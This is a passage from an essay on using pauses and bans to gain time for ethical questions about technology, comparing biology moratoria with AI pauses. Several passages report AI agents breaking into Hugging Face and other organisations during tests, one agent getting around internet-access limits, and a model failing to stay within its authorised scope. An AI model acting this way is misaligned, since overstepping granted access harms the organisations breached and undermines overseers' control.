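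There are partial answers to the difficulty of predicting a technology's effects. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* advises aiming for near-term effects, because these are easier to predict. Nielsen wants people with different outlooks to reassess each technology regularly. Sandberg thinks prediction is also easier when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature, as with research that deliberately makes a virus spread more easily. By that standard, a tool designed to show users the best objections to their own views is a safer investment than one designed to persuade. But the standard gives clear advice in only a few cases.

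### Three pauses in biology

Bostrom may have been too pessimistic about bans. Nielsen compares them to the locks on his house, which won't stop a determined burglar but are still worth having. He also thinks opponents of nuclear power have considerably delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them more expensive to develop, without a direct ban.

Sandberg examined many attempts to stop a technology. Canada prohibited margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because of its dairy industry, and many countries have banned recreational drugs without preventing their production. But in 1995 governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind soldiers before anyone had used them in battle. Human cloning has remained rare, apparently because hardly anyone wants it. Sandberg concludes that a ban can work if the technology needs large, visible equipment, if few people want it, or if one authority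 can decide and enforce. None of the bans he examined was completely effective, but it is easier to stop research than use, because most researchers work openly and want to obey the law.

Three cases from biology show how people use the time they gain by delaying research. In the first, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published the letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* in *Science* in July 1974. They asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments that join genes from different organisms, because a common bacterium might acquire antibiotic resistance or tumour virus genes and then escape. Researchers complied. In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could go ahead with precautions, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. US federal guidelines followed in June 1976.

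The organisers at Asilomar concentrated on accidents and left aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. The ethics of altering human genes became urgent in November 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited as embryos. In *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing*, Lander, Baylis and colleagues (2019) asked countries to forbid such births for a fixed period, suggesting five years, to allow time for moral and social questions as well as medical ones. After that, a country could allow a particular use only if its society broadly agreed. No treaty followed, but many countries already had laws against the practice. In May 2025, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and two partner organisations called for a ten-year moratorium.

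In December 2024, Adamala and colleagues published *Confronting risks of mirror life*, a warning about bacteria built from mirror images of the molecules that living things use. Immune systems might not recognise such bacteria, and natural predators might be unable to control them. Some of the 38 scientists who signed had hoped to build mirror cells. The group thought such cells were at least ten years away and recommended that nobody try to build them unless new evidence showed that it was safe.

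| Technology | What people put off | For how long | What the time was for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Certain experiments that join genes | Seven months until Asilomar, almost two years until the US guidelines | Safety |
| Heritable genome editing | Births from edited embryos | No agreed global period; many national bans continue | Safety and value questions |
| Mirror life | Building mirror bacteria | Since December 2024, with no end date | Safety |

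Heritable genome editing is the only one of these cases in which scientists openly asked for time to consider value questions. The restrictions have held fairly well, but nobody has produced the broad agreement that Lander and colleagues wanted. Experiments can't settle whether parents may choose their children's genes, whereas scientists at Asilomar could specify precautions and then test them.

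Non-experts can use a pause well, however. In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier gene experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents studied them. The council then let the work continue under stricter rules. The residents mostly judged safety, but a similar panel could consider what a company owes its digital workers.

### Calls and pauses in AI

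Advanced AI meets some of Sandberg's conditions for an effective ban. A few companies train the leading systems, and they need thousands of specialised chips. Nielsen adds that one Dutch company, ASML, has a near-monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced chips, and that the United States has used that position to restrict sales to China. But demand for AI is enormous, and no single authority can decide for every country. Nielsen also notes that small teams can often outperform a leading system a few years after its release, so any limit would have to become stricter over time.

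Most calls to slow AI have asked for time to make it safe. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The leading developers carried on. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and controllable, and until there was "strong public buy-in".

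Public buy-in is the demand in these appeals that comes closest to a value question. A company that needed the public's consent would at least have to explain what its system was for and who would benefit. If the public included people outside the company's own country, the farmer in Malawi might finally be heard. But a large majority could still approve a plan that promised cheap meat without mentioning how it would affect chickens.

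Barnett and Scher propose a technical condition for resuming AI development. They want governments to build the legal and technical means to stop advanced AI, which they call an "Off Switch", and to use it until researchers have good reason to believe that progress won't cause a catastrophe. Reaching that point could take decades. In their table of advantages and drawbacks, they describe the halt as "not a complete strategy".

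According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, called in July 2026 for delaying superintelligence until 2040. Its researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down enough for the world to prepare. Although fourteen years is a long time in engineering, it may not be in philosophy, since philosophers' opinions hardly changed between 2009 and 2020.

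Meanwhile, companies became less willing to promise a pause. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This fits Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of a race, in which a leader has less room for caution when a rival is close behind.

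In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities (OpenAI, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, August 2026). Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. Both companies then stopped some of their work (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, September 2026; Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, August 2026; Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026).

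| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some of the training that prepares its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run of this kind | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking ability and some riskier training | Several weeks for the training |
| OpenAI | Most training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | From late September, with no fixed end |

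Safety and security concerns prompted all of these pauses. OpenAI stopped most work with its strongest models in September after an agent got around limits on its internet access, and said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). A model that stayed within its scope but treated animals as worthless would presumably have passed those tests.

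Still, the pauses are evidence against the view that competition makes stopping impossible. OpenAI interrupted valuable work without a treaty, while rivals were close. But the risk of lawsuits and lost customers gives a company reason to stop a system that breaks into other people's computers. It has no comparable reason to stop one that perfectly serves its owners' narrow aims.

Calls to slow down became more ambitious at the same time. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the evaluators. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, September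 2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised to match that commitment. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, according to *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, September 2026).

Evaluators inside a company don't slow it down unless somebody acts on what they find. But they could help with value questions if their task were broader. Besides checking whether a model can build a weapon, they could test whose orders it follows when its instructions conflict, and publish the answer. They might also find a hidden instruction like the one in the drone manufacturer example.

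Governments have agreed on even less. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House accord that no court can enforce. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). A few days earlier, Trump had said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

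The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The channel could keep a misunderstanding from starting a war. Neither country has agreed to slow AI development, but they would probably need to meet regularly before they could.

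By early October 2026, these efforts had led to pauses of a few weeks at two companies, which used the time to try to contain their systems. The efforts had added almost no time for value questions, except indirectly, since people can keep working on those questions if a disaster is avoided. The inspectors and diplomatic channels may prove more valuable than the pauses, because people could later use them to enforce a longer delay.

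### What an agreement would need

An agreement meant to buy time for value questions would need a workable way to end. Nobody can test whether humanity has finished working out a question such as how to treat chickens, so a ban that lasted until the value questions were answered would continue forever or collapse when people lost patience. The parties could instead list a few decisions they have to make before development resumes. They might have to settle who may change the aims of the most powerful systems, give possible digital minds some provisional protection, and promise that nobody will claim other star systems for now. They could do all of this without a correct theory of ethics, and the purpose would be to keep people from making the largest mistakes permanent while they look for one.

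An agreement to pause would also have to include the countries that could otherwise win the race, and give each a way to check on the others. Barnett and Scher's research agenda covers monitoring computing power and protecting both trained models and the methods for building them. Forethought suggests using AI systems as inspectors, since a country might admit an inspector it could trust to reveal nothing unrelated to the inspection. The agreement should also cover chip production, or the pause might end in the rush described earlier.

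A delay would help answer questions of value only if people used it to work on them. If governments funded only the delay, most engineers would study safety and most philosophers would go on much as before. The parties could set aside a small share of what they now spend on AI for panels of residents, research on consciousness and tools that help people examine their own views. They should also keep those tools legal, which favours Forethought's narrow restriction over a ban on all advanced AI. But a narrow restriction is harder to define and easier to evade, so keeping the tools legal would make the delay harder to enforce.

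The people who enforce a delay would need limits on their power. Bostrom argued in 2002 that countries might have to use force against a state that insisted on building something catastrophic. An authority with that much power could cause the lock-in it was meant to prevent, which may be why even Barnett and Scher rate the risk of a harmful lock-in as medium under their preferred halt. The agreement could lapse every three years unless a majority of its members renewed it, so that a small group could not keep it going forever. However, impatient members could then wait for it to expire.

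Perhaps the hardest requirement is to act without a visible disaster to prompt it. The pauses of August and September followed break-ins and other failures that alarmed the companies themselves. When an AI system breaks into a company, the victims complain and newspapers report it. But if a system managed ten million digital workers exactly as their owners wished, the owners would be satisfied and customers would get cheaper services, so the people with the power to stop it would receive no complaints.
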